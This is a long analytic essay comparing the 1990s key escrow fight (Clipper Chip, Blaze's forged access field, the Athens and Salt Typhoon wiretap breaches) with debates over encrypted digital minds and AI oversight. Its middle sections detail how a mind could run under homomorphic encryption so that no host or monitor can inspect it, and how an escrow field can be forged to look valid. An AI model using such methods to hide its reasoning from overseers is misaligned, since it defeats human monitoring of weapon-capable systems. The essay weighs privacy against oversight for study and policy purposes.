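# Encrypted minds and the crypto wars: how far the lessons of key escrow apply to minds that could design weapons

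## Encrypted messages, encrypted minds and the argument from one to the other

The crypto wars are the disputes, running since the 1990s, over whether governments may restrict strong encryption or require access to what it protects. In the best-known episode, the US government tried to get a spare key to the public's encrypted phone calls but gave up after several years. That defeat is now a precedent in a debate about minds that might run on computers, as emulated human brains or as AI systems. If such a mind ran encrypted, nobody who controlled the computer could read its thoughts. Privacy advocates cite the 1990s against any demand that an outsider be able to look in. Their opponents answer that an encrypted mind, unlike an encrypted message, might design a weapon.

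A digital mind is any mind that runs as a computation, and an encrypted mind is a digital mind whose host cannot read it. Most of the dispute can leave open whether such minds are conscious. An overseer is whoever has the task of checking what digital minds do, such as a state, a company or perhaps an automated system. The worry is about weapon-capable minds, which can do the expert work of designing a weapon that could kill very many people or disable critical systems. Hardly anyone has written about encrypted minds specifically, so most of the evidence has to come from related subjects (the history of encryption, today's AI systems and human weapons programmes), and some of it applies to them better than the rest.

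### Keys and scrambled messages

Encryption turns readable information, the plaintext, into ciphertext that makes no sense to anyone without the key. *Key Concepts in Encryption*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, starts with the cipher that Julius Caesar used, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, MEET AT NOON becomes PHHW DW QRRQ. The rule is the cipher, and the number three is the key. Caesar's cipher has only 25 useful keys, so anyone can try them all, but a modern cipher such as AES has more keys than any computer could work through.

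With a cipher of this kind, both correspondents need the same key, which is hard to arrange if they have never met. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a solution in 1976. In public-key cryptography, each person has two mathematically linked keys. Ben publishes one, which anybody can use to lock a message to him, and keeps the other private. Only the private key can unlock the message. Ben can also sign a document with his private key, and anyone who has his public key can then check that the document came from him and that nobody has changed it since.

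Suppose Ann sends Ben her message about noon through a messaging app. On some services, her phone encrypts the message and sends it to the company's computers, which decrypt it and encrypt it again before sending it to Ben. The company can read the message and give it to a police officer who brings a warrant. With end-to-end encryption, Ann's phone encrypts the message with Ben's public key before sending it, so the company relays a message it can't read. The company still sees the metadata: that Ann wrote to Ben, when, and by what route. Key escrow would add a third party, who keeps a copy of the decryption key and releases it to authorised investigators.

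### From Clipper to the present

The crypto wars began in earnest on 16 April 1993, according to *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), when the White House unveiled the Clipper Chip. This government-designed microchip would encrypt telephone calls while two federal agencies each held half of a copy of its key. A security flaw and broad opposition ended Clipper within two years, and later plans for private firms to hold the keys also failed. US law classed strong encryption as a munition until 1996, and officials continued to restrict its export after that. In September 1999 the White House announced that it would drop virtually all the limits on retail products, and new rules followed in January 2000. The dispute resumed in September 2014, when Apple and Google announced that they would encrypt phones by default. James Comey, then director of the FBI, complained of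 "going dark", and in July 2015, according to Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy*, he told a Senate committee that end-to-end encryption kept investigators from evidence they needed. The FBI then tried to force Apple to unlock the iPhone of Syed Farook, one of the San Bernardino attackers. It got into that phone, but the wider dispute over end-to-end encryption has continued.

The law article *Encryption and Globalization 15 Years Later*, whose abstract Schneier (2026) posted in *End-to-End Encryption and "Going Dark"*, treats the current dispute over encryption as the third round. In the second, from roughly 2010 to 2015, encryption protected messages in transit, but investigators could still get them from the cloud provider. Now nobody between the sender and recipient can read the plaintext.

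Several governments are still pressing for access to encrypted data. Britain ordered Apple in January 2025 to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, dropped the demand after months of talks with the US administration, and later issued a second order that covers only British customers. A London tribunal confirmed in November 2026 that the second order exists, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*. The tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), expect the full hearing in the first half of 2027. EU negotiators, by contrast, have provisionally left end-to-end encrypted content out of a planned law against child sexual abuse, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). In the United States, Mullin (2026) warns in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at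 Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote* that Congress may pass the STOP CSAM Act as part of a defence bill that it can hardly refuse. He regards the act as a threat to anyone who uses encrypted messaging.

### A spare key and a leaky border

People conclude from this history that nobody can keep a spare key safe and that nobody can stop software from spreading, and they often treat these two lessons as one.

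*Keys Under Doormats* (Neumann and colleagues, 2015) is the fullest short statement of the spare-key lesson. It was written by fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, including Diffie, many of whom had studied key escrow in the 1990s. Their case is about engineering. Well-designed systems now delete each decryption key immediately after use, so a thief who breaks in today cannot read yesterday's messages. Giving investigators access on demand means keeping those keys. It also means adding new machinery to a vast number of products, and each added feature can interact with others to create a security hole. Testers would struggle to find these holes because investigators would mostly use the machinery in secret. Whoever stores the keys also attracts attackers, and Neumann and colleagues note that Chinese agents once got into Google's own database of surveillance targets. Access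 on demand also raises a political difficulty, since a company that opens its system to one government will get requests from others, and somebody has to decide which governments should have access.

Clipper's failure alone does not establish any of this. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that key escrow failed because the industry feared losing sales abroad. If so, the outcome of the 1990s is weak evidence about security, and the spare-key lesson has to rest on the engineers' reasons, which look strong enough to support it.

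The containment lesson comes from different events. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email and files. Copies reached users abroad although people had uploaded it only to American sites, and the Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could send a cryptography textbook overseas. The department allowed the book but not a floppy disk holding the source code printed in it. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had listed 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the count and found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them foreign, with no difference in advertised strength between American and foreign products. When the anonymous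 developers of the disk-encryption program TrueCrypt abandoned it in 2014, at least three successor projects continued the work, in France, Germany and Tanzania. Schneier and colleagues conclude that a careful criminal would switch to a product without a back door, so the back door would affect only people who had not thought about the matter.

Each lesson could be true without the other. A spare key would be dangerous even if everyone obeyed the law and used the official product, and criminals would evade a mandate even if the vault that held the keys were perfectly secure. The spare-key lesson matters more in the debate over minds, because it is a reason against demanding access at all. The containment lesson bears on whether a government could enforce a ban on encrypted minds, and the 1990s may be a poor guide to that. Karn's forbidden code fitted on a floppy disk, whereas a mind might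 need a great deal of hardware, which is easier to find.

### A home that the host cannot enter

The most detailed account of an encrypted mind is Paul Christiano's *Secure homes for digital people* (2021). Christiano, an AI safety researcher, begins with the dangers to the mind itself. If a person runs as software on hardware that someone else controls, a thief could steal their code and run any number of copies in horrible conditions. He points to *Lena*, a short story by qntm about a scanned brain that strangers copy and put to work. He wanted such people to have some control over what they sense and experience, and some protection against being copied or reset to an earlier state.

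His remedy is a "home", a simple virtual environment that the person governs completely. The person decides whether and how to hear messages from outside, can pause for as long as they like, and has private storage and computers to use for any purpose. An engineer then puts the person and the home in one protected program and, ideally, destroys every unprotected copy.

Christiano spells out the mechanism in an appendix. Call the complete state of person and home at a given moment S[t]. Running the mind means applying the same computation C over and over, each time taking in the current state and any input from outside and producing the next state and an output:

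(S[t+1], output[t]) = C(S[t], input[t])

In the protected version, the host holds S[t] only as an encrypted and signed copy, S′[t], along with a controller program containing a secret key that the host cannot extract. One step of the mind's life then goes as follows.

1. The host gives the controller S′[t] and the new input.
2. The controller checks the signature. If the host has tampered with the state, the check fails.
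3. The controller decrypts S′[t], inside the protected program, and recovers S[t].
4. It applies C, which is the moment at which the mind actually thinks, and obtains the new state and the output.
5. It encrypts and signs the new state and hands back S′[t+1] along with the output.

The host sees only scrambled data going in and out, and whatever the occupant chose to say. The encryption keeps the host from reading the mind, and the signature keeps the host from editing it. The host can still switch the person off, run several copies, or restore an old snapshot and try a billion different inputs on it until one gets the response the host wants. To stop the copying and rewinding, Christiano adds a small tamper-resistant chip that stamps every input with the next number in a sequence, and the controller refuses any input whose number is out of sequence. He acknowledges that someone might still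 break the cryptography, find a bug in the home, or talk the occupant into giving their own code away.

Three technologies come up in discussions of encrypted minds, and each hides something different. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and only the holder of the key can read the result. Program obfuscation scrambles a program so that anybody can run it and see its outputs, but nobody can work out how it produces them. A secure enclave is a walled-off part of a processor, designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read its contents. Its protection depends on how secure the chip is and how far the company that made it can be trusted.

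A simple example illustrates homomorphic encryption. Ann hides the number 7 by adding a secret 40 to it and gives a stranger the result, 47. The stranger adds 5, as asked, and returns 52. Ann subtracts her 40 and gets 12, the right answer, and the stranger has seen neither the 7 nor the 12. Real schemes are far harder to break and can handle any calculation. Christiano's controller needs obfuscation because it has to carry its own key where attackers can examine it, but obfuscating a whole mind would slow it by a factor closer to ten billion than to ten. He therefore suggests running most of the mind under homomorphic encryption and obfuscating only the small part that checks and decrypts the results. Even so, he expects most digital people would never have this protection.

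In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, jessicata (2025) takes up a thought experiment from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and imagines a mind running under homomorphic encryption while someone carries the key away, a centimetre at a time, to a distance of a light-year. The key is then gone altogether, but the computation continues exactly as before, and jessicata argues that the mind stays conscious. For oversight, it matters more that a mind could go on thinking with no key anywhere for an investigator to seize, although nobody could then decrypt its outputs. To pass a weapon design to the outside world, a hidden mind needs either a key in somebody's possession or a controller, like Christiano's, that can output plaintext.

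Nobody has run a whole mind this way. Christiano's text describes a design, and the closest products, such as WhatsApp's encrypted AI chats, aim to protect what a user tells a model.

### The argument, step by step

With these pieces in place, the case that privacy advocates build on the crypto wars runs roughly like this.

1. To require that investigators can read encrypted messages is to require that someone keep a spare key, or a back door that does the same job.
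2. Nobody can keep such a key safe, so the requirement endangers everyone whose messages it opens.
3. Investigators who lack the key do lose something, but they have other methods, and the loss is bearable.
4. Governments should therefore not require access to encrypted messages.
5. To require that an overseer can read digital minds is also to require a spare key, and what premises 2 and 3 assert of messages is true of minds as well.
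6. Governments should therefore not require that digital minds be readable.

Premise 3 is easy to overlook, but the argument fails without it, because a dangerous key might still be worth having if the alternative were worse. For messages, the historical evidence for the premise is decent. Neumann and colleagues recall that in 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years at most 40% of wiretaps, and possibly none, would be intelligible. That did not happen, and they judge that by 2015 the police had much better surveillance than in 1992.

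Step 5 argues from messages to minds by analogy. The two differ in many ways, but a difference defeats the analogy only if the conclusion depends on the feature that differs. For example, Clipper protected phone calls and today's apps protect text, but the lesson about spare keys still applies because it never depended on voices. A difference can also strengthen an analogy. Neumann and colleagues found the internet of 2015 far more complex than that of the 1990s, and concluded that mandatory access would do more damage than it would have in the 1990s.

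Opponents reply that a message cannot design a weapon. Premise 2 does not depend on this point, because a thief can steal a key whatever it protects, and the theft is much worse if the key protects a mind that could design weapons. Premise 3 does depend on it, because investigators could tolerate losing some wiretaps partly because a message does nothing by itself. The record of the 1990s cannot settle whether they could also tolerate not knowing what a capable weapon designer is working on.

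The claim in step 5 that reading minds would require a spare key can be doubted for a separate reason. An overseer might instead use an automated inspector, a program that examines the whole mind but reports only a narrow verdict, such as whether the mind is designing a weapon. No person would then read the mind's thoughts, and there might be no vault of keys to rob. But Neumann and colleagues apply their warning to systems that hand over plaintext directly as well as to stored keys, arguing that intruders can use any entrance built for the police. To avoid this objection, an inspector with a full view of every mind would have to be one that intruders could not use.

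## The case for private minds: why key escrow failed and what that implies

Clipper's collapse proves little on its own, so privacy advocates have to rely on the engineers' objections to key escrow. Clipper is still the best place to start because the government bought thousands of units and an outsider obtained and tested the hardware. It was designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government.

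### How Clipper worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls. The NSA feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and hurriedly designed a substitute chip, Clipper, that gave police a way to decrypt calls. AT&T adopted the chip and recalled the original model. In return the government agreed to buy a large number of the new devices, at over $1,000 each. Blaze (2011) recounts this in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. He had just started as a security researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, and learned of the escrow plan from the New York Times. Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, puts the Justice Department's order alone at nine thousand. Nobody had to buy a Clipper phone, but officials hoped that their own purchases would make it the standard.

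Suppose Ann calls Ben and both have Clipper phones. The phones first agree on a session key, an 80-bit number for this call only. Ann's chip also contains a unit key, a second secret number that belongs to that chip for life. The escrowed copy is of the unit key. Before Ben's chip will decrypt anything, it has to receive a Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, from Ann's chip. The field is 128 bits long, and Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, lists its contents:

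- 32 bits for the serial number of Ann's chip
- 80 bits for the session key, encrypted with Ann's unit key
- 16 bits for a checksum, a short number computed from the other data, which lets the receiving chip detect errors and tampering

Ann's chip encrypts all of this with a "family key" common to every Clipper chip and sends it along with the call. A wiretap then works as follows.

1. The police record the call, including the LEAF.
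2. They decrypt the LEAF with the family key and read the serial number.
3. They take the serial number and their legal authority to the two escrow agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury. Each agency returns its half of the unit key.
4. They combine the halves into the unit key.
5. They use the unit key to decrypt the session key, and the session key to decrypt the call.

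Each "half" is as long as the whole key. To combine them, the police compare the two bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, so that 1011 and 0110 give 1101. One half alone reveals nothing about the key, so a corrupt clerk at one agency would need an accomplice at the other. But step 4 gives the police the key to Ann's chip as well as the key to this call, and with the chip's key they can open any recorded call that the chip encrypted, before or after this one.

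### A forged field

The NSA lent Blaze a newer device from the same family, a plug-in computer card for encrypting email and files, and let him publish whatever he found. He wanted to know what stopped a user from keeping the strong cipher and leaving out the field that gave police access to the messages.

Ben's chip has the session key and the family key but not Ann's unit key, so it cannot check whether those 80 encrypted bits really contain the session key. It can only test the checksum. Blaze tried changing a single bit of a valid field and reusing a field from an earlier session, and the card rejected both. But the checksum has only 16 bits, so 2^112 of the 2^128 possible fields will pass for any given session, and a random field will pass about once in 65,536 tries.

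Ann can therefore have her computer generate random 128-bit strings and test each on her own card until the card accepts one. She sends that string to Ben, whose card accepts it too. Police who decrypt the field will find a correct checksum but a meaningless serial number and key.

A random guess succeeds with probability 1/65,536, so the search takes 65,536 tries on average. At about 38 milliseconds per try, Blaze's card would need 42 minutes, and sixty cards would need less than 45 seconds. A draft from May 1994 gave 28 minutes, which Bellovin (1994), in *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack*, reached by assuming half as many tries at 50 milliseconds each. Random guessing needs the full 65,536, so the later figure of 42 minutes is sounder. Two users who both wanted to cheat could skip the search. Ben's card could generate and load its own valid field, so Ann would never have to send one.

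With a 32-bit checksum, the search would have taken a single card about five years, but the field had no room for the extra bits. Blaze suggested including only 64 bits of the encrypted session key and having the police guess the other 16. The NSA instead made the card reset after ten wrong fields, which lengthened the search only to 46 minutes, according to Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*.

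The government replied on 2 June 1994, the day the story made the front page of the New York Times. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that the flaw did not let anyone eavesdrop on other people, and that the search took too long for a telephone call. Blaze had conceded both points. NIST added that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would choose something simpler, such as a phone without escrow, so methods like Blaze's were "very unlikely to be employed in actual communications". An AT&T spokesman told CyberWire Dispatch, in *Jacking in from the SNAFU Port* (1994), that the weakness was in the computer card and not in Clipper telephones. The Times story, Markoff's *Flaw Discovered in Federal Plan for Wiretapping* (1994), quoted Martin Hellman, who thought the government was counting on most crooks not to bother. Hellman gave the example of Oliver North,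 the White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, who was clever and careful about security but overlooked the backup tapes of his own email.

NIST's reply is fair for ordinary crime, because most criminals are careless and a wiretap that works on most of them is useful. It is much weaker for minds that could design weapons. There, an overseer is looking for a very small number of people, some of them patient and skilled, and any of them would spend 42 minutes to stay hidden. Privacy advocates can use the same reply to argue that an access rule would expose everybody who complied and might still miss the person it was written for. A forged field also looks valid until the police try to use it. An overseer who relied on something similar for minds might not discover that an escrowed key was worthless until they needed it.

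Blaze's attack may have hastened Clipper's end, but it did not cause it. Monteiro notes that nobody found a flaw that exposed users' data, and attributes the failure to organised opposition over the harm to innovation and trade. More than 50,000 people signed a petition against the plan. Blaze himself thinks escrow would have failed even with a sound LEAF, partly because of the growing database of keys and partly because Clipper required special hardware when ordinary software could encrypt for almost nothing.

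That second reason will not help minds much. In the 1990s the market favoured encryption because it was nearly free. With the methods now known, hiding a whole mind from its host is extremely expensive, while running it in the open is cheap. Companies might not put up much resistance to a rule that minds must be readable, so the case against the rule has to rest on the harm it would do.

### The engineers' objections

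*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, & Trusted Third Party Encryption* (1998; first edition 1997) gives the fullest account of that harm for messages. Abelson, Anderson and nine colleagues, including Blaze, Bellovin and Diffie, examined what any system would need to give governments fast, secret access to everyone's plaintext, and what could go wrong with it. They deliberately left aside how much the police would gain, and said that supporters of access had to show that the benefits outweighed the risks.

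Their first objection is that access creates a new path to the plaintext, one that the user does not control and is not supposed to notice. When an ordinary business recovers an employee's key, the employee usually knows and can complain. Government access has to be secret, so the person with the strongest reason to spot a mistake or a fraud is not told about it. The people who run the system can also abuse it, out of greed or conviction or because they are being blackmailed. A whole agency might do so, for example by reading foreign companies' messages to benefit its own country's firms.

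Escrowed keys also attract thieves. A criminal who would not spend a million dollars to read one company's email might spend it to read the email of ten thousand companies, and an escrow agent keeps all their keys in one place. Each encrypted message must also identify where its key is stored, so an attacker knows where to look. Splitting keys between agencies, as Clipper did, makes theft harder but at least doubles the agents' costs, and the police still have to combine the pieces somewhere. Blaze later told a National Academies workshop that Clipper's central database had "amplified the risks extraordinarily", even though two agencies shared it.

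Escrow also prevents forward secrecy, the protection that comes from destroying each key after use. Without escrow, even Ann and Ben couldn't decrypt yesterday's call, because they would have destroyed its key.

"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" estimated that a recovery system would have to serve over 17,000 law-enforcement agencies in the United States alone, and handle about 100 million internet users by 2000 and hundreds of billions of session keys. For every request, a recovery centre would have to verify the officer, the court order, the target and the dates covered, find the key, deliver it securely and keep a record. US rules allowed two hours for all this, at any time of day or night. An office supervisor can recognise a colleague who has lost a key, but a recovery centre dealing with a stranger from one of 17,000 agencies has to rely on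 documents or digital signatures. If the system also holds signature keys, a thief can steal an officer's signature key and use it to request more keys.

All of this costs money, and saving money usually makes the system less safe. The cheapest design encrypts every session key with one master key belonging to the recovery agent. This is easy to build and check, but theft of the master key exposes every user. A key that covers too much causes trouble even when its holder is honest. Monteiro mentions that the FBI, pursuing Edward Snowden, got a court order for an email provider's private encryption keys, which also protected the provider's other customers.

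The objection about scale is weaker than the others, because its figures describe the internet of the 1990s and computers now handle far more keys every day. The objections about insiders, targets and forward secrecy do not depend on the technology of the time. Abelson and colleagues also conceded that it was fairly easy to build a small system that recovers keys according to some policy, and that many organisations already had one. The trouble came from combining secrecy, speed and universal coverage. Anyone applying their argument to minds therefore has to say how many minds the overseer would cover, and how quickly and secretly it would need to inspect them.

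### Athens and Salt Typhoon

When Abelson and colleagues wrote, their warnings about intruders were mostly predictions. Two later break-ins allow a rough test.

In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders tapped about a hundred mobile phones on the network of Vodafone Greece, including the prime minister's. The network's Ericsson switches already contained software that let an operator copy calls for the police, and the intruders installed a program that turned it on and hid its use. Vodafone Greece had not bought the companion product that would have managed and recorded such taps. The operation ran for months, until technicians discovered it while investigating undelivered text messages.

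In 2024 a Chinese hacking group called Salt Typhoon broke into several large American telephone companies. US officials said the hackers had copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders, as well as the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. Green (2025), in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, writes that the group "essentially owned" the American telephone network by compromising its wiretapping systems. This slightly overstates the role of those systems, because the hackers also exploited ordinary flaws in routers. But a list of the people whose phones the FBI is tapping is very useful to a foreign intelligence service, and without wiretapping systems the companies would have had no such list for hackers to steal.

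Both cases fit the objections about new paths and attractive targets, and Athens also shows why secrecy is dangerous, because nobody notices a hidden tap, whether it is legal or not. Neither case involved a store of escrowed keys, so neither tests whether splitting keys between agencies works. They are also a biased sample, since nobody reports wiretapping systems that intruders left alone or break-ins that remain undiscovered. They do show that capable attackers go after such systems and sometimes succeed against large, well-funded companies.

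Some intelligence veterans agree with the engineers. *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (Preneel, 2026) reports that former directors of the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security came out against key escrow in 2015.

### The least trusted country

Even if the United States could guard its keys perfectly, Ann's messages would still be at risk if she used a product sold around the world, because other governments would demand the same access. The whole system would then be no more secure than it was in the country that guarded its keys worst or used them most brutally. Lawyers and engineers call this the least trusted country problem.

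If, for illustration, thirty governments each held a key that opens everything, and each had a 98% chance of getting through a year without losing it, the chance that all thirty would do so is 0.98^30, or about 55%. Even if every government were fairly careful, at least one would lose its key in almost half of all years. This assumes that the thirty risks are independent, which they would not quite be. Some governments would also do harm without losing their keys, by using them under their own laws to find dissidents.

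The least trusted country problem made American industry fear losing foreign sales in the 1990s. Monteiro recounts that when the United States asked the other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to support key escrow, only France and Britain did. In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, Whittaker (2024), the president of the messaging service Signal, makes the same point about current proposals, arguing that a back door put into a network in one place corrupts it everywhere, so a British law could endanger the Belarusian government-in-exile. The law article whose abstract Schneier posted in July 2026 concludes that the problem still applies to end-to-end encryption.

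Key escrow for messages raises the problem of which countries should hold the keys, because the sender and recipient may be in different ones. Whether minds raise the same problem depends on whether they stay in one country. A mind runs on particular machines in a particular place, so if each country held keys only to the minds on its own territory, a careless government would endanger only those. But a mind that runs as software can move over a network in minutes, and a prudent one would keep backups in several countries. If every government on its route kept a copy of the key, the mind would be only as safe as the worst of them allowed, and a government that regarded digital people as property could legally use its copy.

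### What a thief gets with the key to a mind

The privacy advocates' argument against key escrow is much stronger when the key protects a mind. Stealing the key to someone's messages exposes only what they wrote, though in some countries a single message can get a person killed. Stealing the key to an encrypted mind gives the thief possession of the mind itself.

In Paul Christiano's design for a digital person's home, escrow would give someone else a second copy of the controller's hidden key. A thief who stole that copy would also need S′[t], the encrypted copy of the person's state, but a dishonest host already has it and would need only the key. With both, the thief could recover S[t], the complete person at a given moment, and run the next step on any sufficiently powerful computer without the controller.

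The thief can then start a thousand copies, or run one copy for an hour, reset it and try different questions until it reveals a password. The thief can also edit its memories or loyalties and see what the altered person does. A copy that somebody else controls loses the protections of the home, such as the power to pause or to refuse a message. The chip that numbers inputs to prevent rewinding has no effect on a program that doesn't check the numbers. If the mind is conscious, the thief can torture it and every copy for as long as the electricity lasts.

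An overseer could not avoid this by holding a key that only reads, because a mind, unlike a message, can be run by anyone who can read its complete state. Abelson and colleagues drew a similar distinction between the keys that keep a message confidential and the keys that sign it. They argued that the police have no use for signature keys, and that anyone who steals one can impersonate its owner. An escrow agency for minds could likewise hold the decryption key and leave the signing key in the home. A thief then couldn't slip an altered state back into the original home, but could still run a stolen copy on another machine, which need not check signatures. To be safe, an overseer would have to see much less than the whole state, or use an automated inspector that never let the state out.

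Recovery is also harder with a stolen mind than with a lost signature key. Someone who loses a signature key can cancel it and get another with the same rights, so Abelson and colleagues saw no reason for anyone to keep a spare. The owner of a stolen mind can change the keys that protect the system it was stolen from, but that doesn't stop the copies already running elsewhere.

Forward secrecy works differently for minds because a mind's current state includes its memories. A thief who opens that state learns about the past even if the old keys have been destroyed. Destroying old keys would still make old backups useless, but if an escrow agency kept those keys, somebody could use them to wake up the person stored in any forgotten backup.

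Some of these harms disappear if digital minds are not conscious, but what the thief has taken is still valuable. Anyone who broke into a vault of keys to weapon-capable minds, and also had the encrypted files, would gain weapon designers. The more dangerous the opponents of encrypted minds believe these minds to be, the more they should worry about the vault. Suppose that access would let overseers stop *a* weapon projects a year, and that stolen keys would let thieves start *b* new ones. If the projects are equally harmful, escrow makes the world safer from such weapons only if *a* is larger than *b*, and even then the suffering and theft of ordinary digital people count against it. Nobody has a good estimate of either number. The value of *b* depends on how many keys the vault holds and how often people break into such places, and Athens and Salt Typhoon suggest that it is not zero. Privacy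 advocates cannot assume that *a* is small, however, and the 1998 report does not support that assumption, because it leaves out the benefits of escrow.

### How the argument has reached AI

Cryptographers have begun to apply the lessons of the crypto wars to AI, but they write about the data people give to AI systems, not the thoughts of a digital person.

*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a messaging service can add an AI assistant and still call itself end-to-end encrypted. It concludes that nobody should train shared models on encrypted messages. An assistant may process messages on the user's own device where possible, and elsewhere only if no third party can see or use the content without breaking the encryption. The assistant should generally be off until the user turns it on.

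Their definition of confidentiality is stricter than most people would expect. An outsider may learn a message's length but must be unable to guess anything else about it noticeably better than by chance. Learning which letter it begins with, or whether it contains a certain word, counts as a breach. Applied to minds, this standard would rule out even a program that reported only whether a mind was designing a weapon. Supporters of oversight may reasonably call the standard too strict for minds, but they would then be asking for an exception to it, however little the program revealed.

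Knodel and colleagues also point out that encryption protects people better when everybody uses it. If only one political group uses an app, having the app reveals a person's politics even though the messages stay secret. Similarly, if few minds were encrypted, a refugee hiding from a violent government and a weapon designer hiding from the police would both stand out, and an overseer might treat them alike. Privacy advocates therefore have a reason to want encryption for minds to be the norm rather than a special permission.

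Green comes closest to the subject of minds. He expects AI agents to read their users' messages, reply on their behalf and build a detailed picture of their lives. Most of this would happen on remote servers, because phones are too weak and homomorphic encryption can handle only very small models. Once such an agent exists, he argues, the technical protections matter less than who is allowed to question it. A government could ask the agent whether its owner was cheating on taxes, and claim that this respected the owner's privacy because no officer had looked through any papers. He is not confident that societies will refuse to allow this. Green's agent is separate from its owner, but a digital person would be the software itself. A government with the right to question the software would therefore be questioning the person, who might be unable to stay silent.

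Whittaker is less satisfied than most with the privacy side's victory in the 1990s. She accepts that free access to strong encryption was important, but argues that it left companies to decide whom encryption would protect. They used it for payments and their own databases, and built a business on watching their customers. After Jessica Burgess, a mother in Nebraska, helped her daughter get an abortion, Meta gave the police their unencrypted messages, which became key evidence against both of them. On this account, the failure of key escrow was not enough to secure privacy. That applies even more to digital people, who would depend on a host for every moment of thought. A law that merely allowed encrypted minds would not help someone whose host refused to run them.

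Most of the objections so far concern access that leaks or is abused. Monteiro, who also opposes reducing privacy to security, asks what objections would remain if neither happened. Cryptographers are working on what he calls lawful-surveillance protocols, which are meant to give the authorities access without weakening everyone else's protection. If they succeed, a person who objected to key escrow only because keys get stolen would have no objection left. Yet many critics of key escrow also opposed Apple's plan, since abandoned, to have iPhones check for images of child abuse, and Monteiro argues that their reasons went beyond security. He doesn't offer a theory of what privacy includes besides security. The gap between the two is easier to see with digital minds, because even a perfectly secure access system would let an official read somebody's thoughts.

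## The case for oversight: a message carries a plan, a mind can make one

Supporters of oversight can accept every engineering objection to key escrow and still want someone to be able to inspect digital minds, because they think an encrypted mind could hide something much worse than a conversation.

### Where the plan comes from

Suppose Ann is a chemist who has worked out how to make a new poison, and she sends Ben the recipe in an encrypted message. Police who cannot read the message have missed a copy of the recipe, but the original is still in Ann's head and probably in her notebooks. Encryption did not help her invent it. Now suppose that Ben knows no chemistry but runs an encrypted mind that does, and he asks it for a poison that nobody has made before. If the mind succeeds, it creates the recipe under encryption, and no human has it until the mind answers Ben.

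Unlike a message, which moves knowledge that somebody already has, a mind can produce new knowledge. This matters because governments control some weapons partly by controlling what people know. They classify documents and vet the people who read them, but they cannot classify a design that no one has thought of yet.

AI systems already produce knowledge of this kind. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that is a candidate for a US government standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The researcher in charge was not an expert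 in the relevant branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project, so the idea did not come from a person. Although nobody uses HAWK yet, and a mathematical attack on a signature scheme is far from a weapon that kills people, the model produced offensive knowledge that its operator lacked.

A more serious case followed on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and are hurrying to move their own systems to newer standards. They could do this because their researchers could see what the models had produced. If the same models had been running encrypted for a private owner,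 the owner alone would have decided whether to warn anyone.

In the same statement, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Oversight may be limited in a similar way, since an overseer who could read only the minds in one country would miss plans made by minds elsewhere.

### Governing the hardware

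Nobody seems to have published this argument in full as a case against encrypted minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman come close in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), where they write that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers. They offer their propositions tentatively and say they are not ready to endorse them.

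They begin with the safety of the minds themselves, and weapons are not their main reason for oversight. The owner of a computer could create, imprison, torture or kill a digital mind inside it without anyone outside noticing, so they suggest something like child protective services. They turn next to property, pointing out that pirating a mind's software can amount to kidnapping. They then add that misaligned or criminal AIs might be highly dangerous during some phases of the transition to machine intelligence, and might need close surveillance. Elsewhere they warn that advanced AI would speed up innovation, including innovations that make the means of global destruction widely available. They also think that where a lack of knowledge keeps people from making biological weapons, unrestricted access to AI help may be too risky without other safeguards. These remarks contain most of the argument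 about making knowledge, though the surveillance they have in mind might be temporary.

Protecting minds and preventing weapons require different kinds of access. An overseer could protect a mind from its host by checking that the host was running it in a sealed home like Christiano's, without reading its thoughts. To find out whether the mind was designing a weapon, the overseer or an automated inspector would have to look inside it.

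One awkward case in between is what Bostrom and Shulman call "mind crime", where an AI creates conscious beings within its own mind and abuses them. They conclude that regulators may need to monitor harms that happen entirely in an AI's private thought. Similarly, the occupant of a home like Christiano's could lock another person inside one of its private computers. Privacy advocates who want encryption to protect digital people can't easily dismiss this, because the prisoner would be a digital person too.

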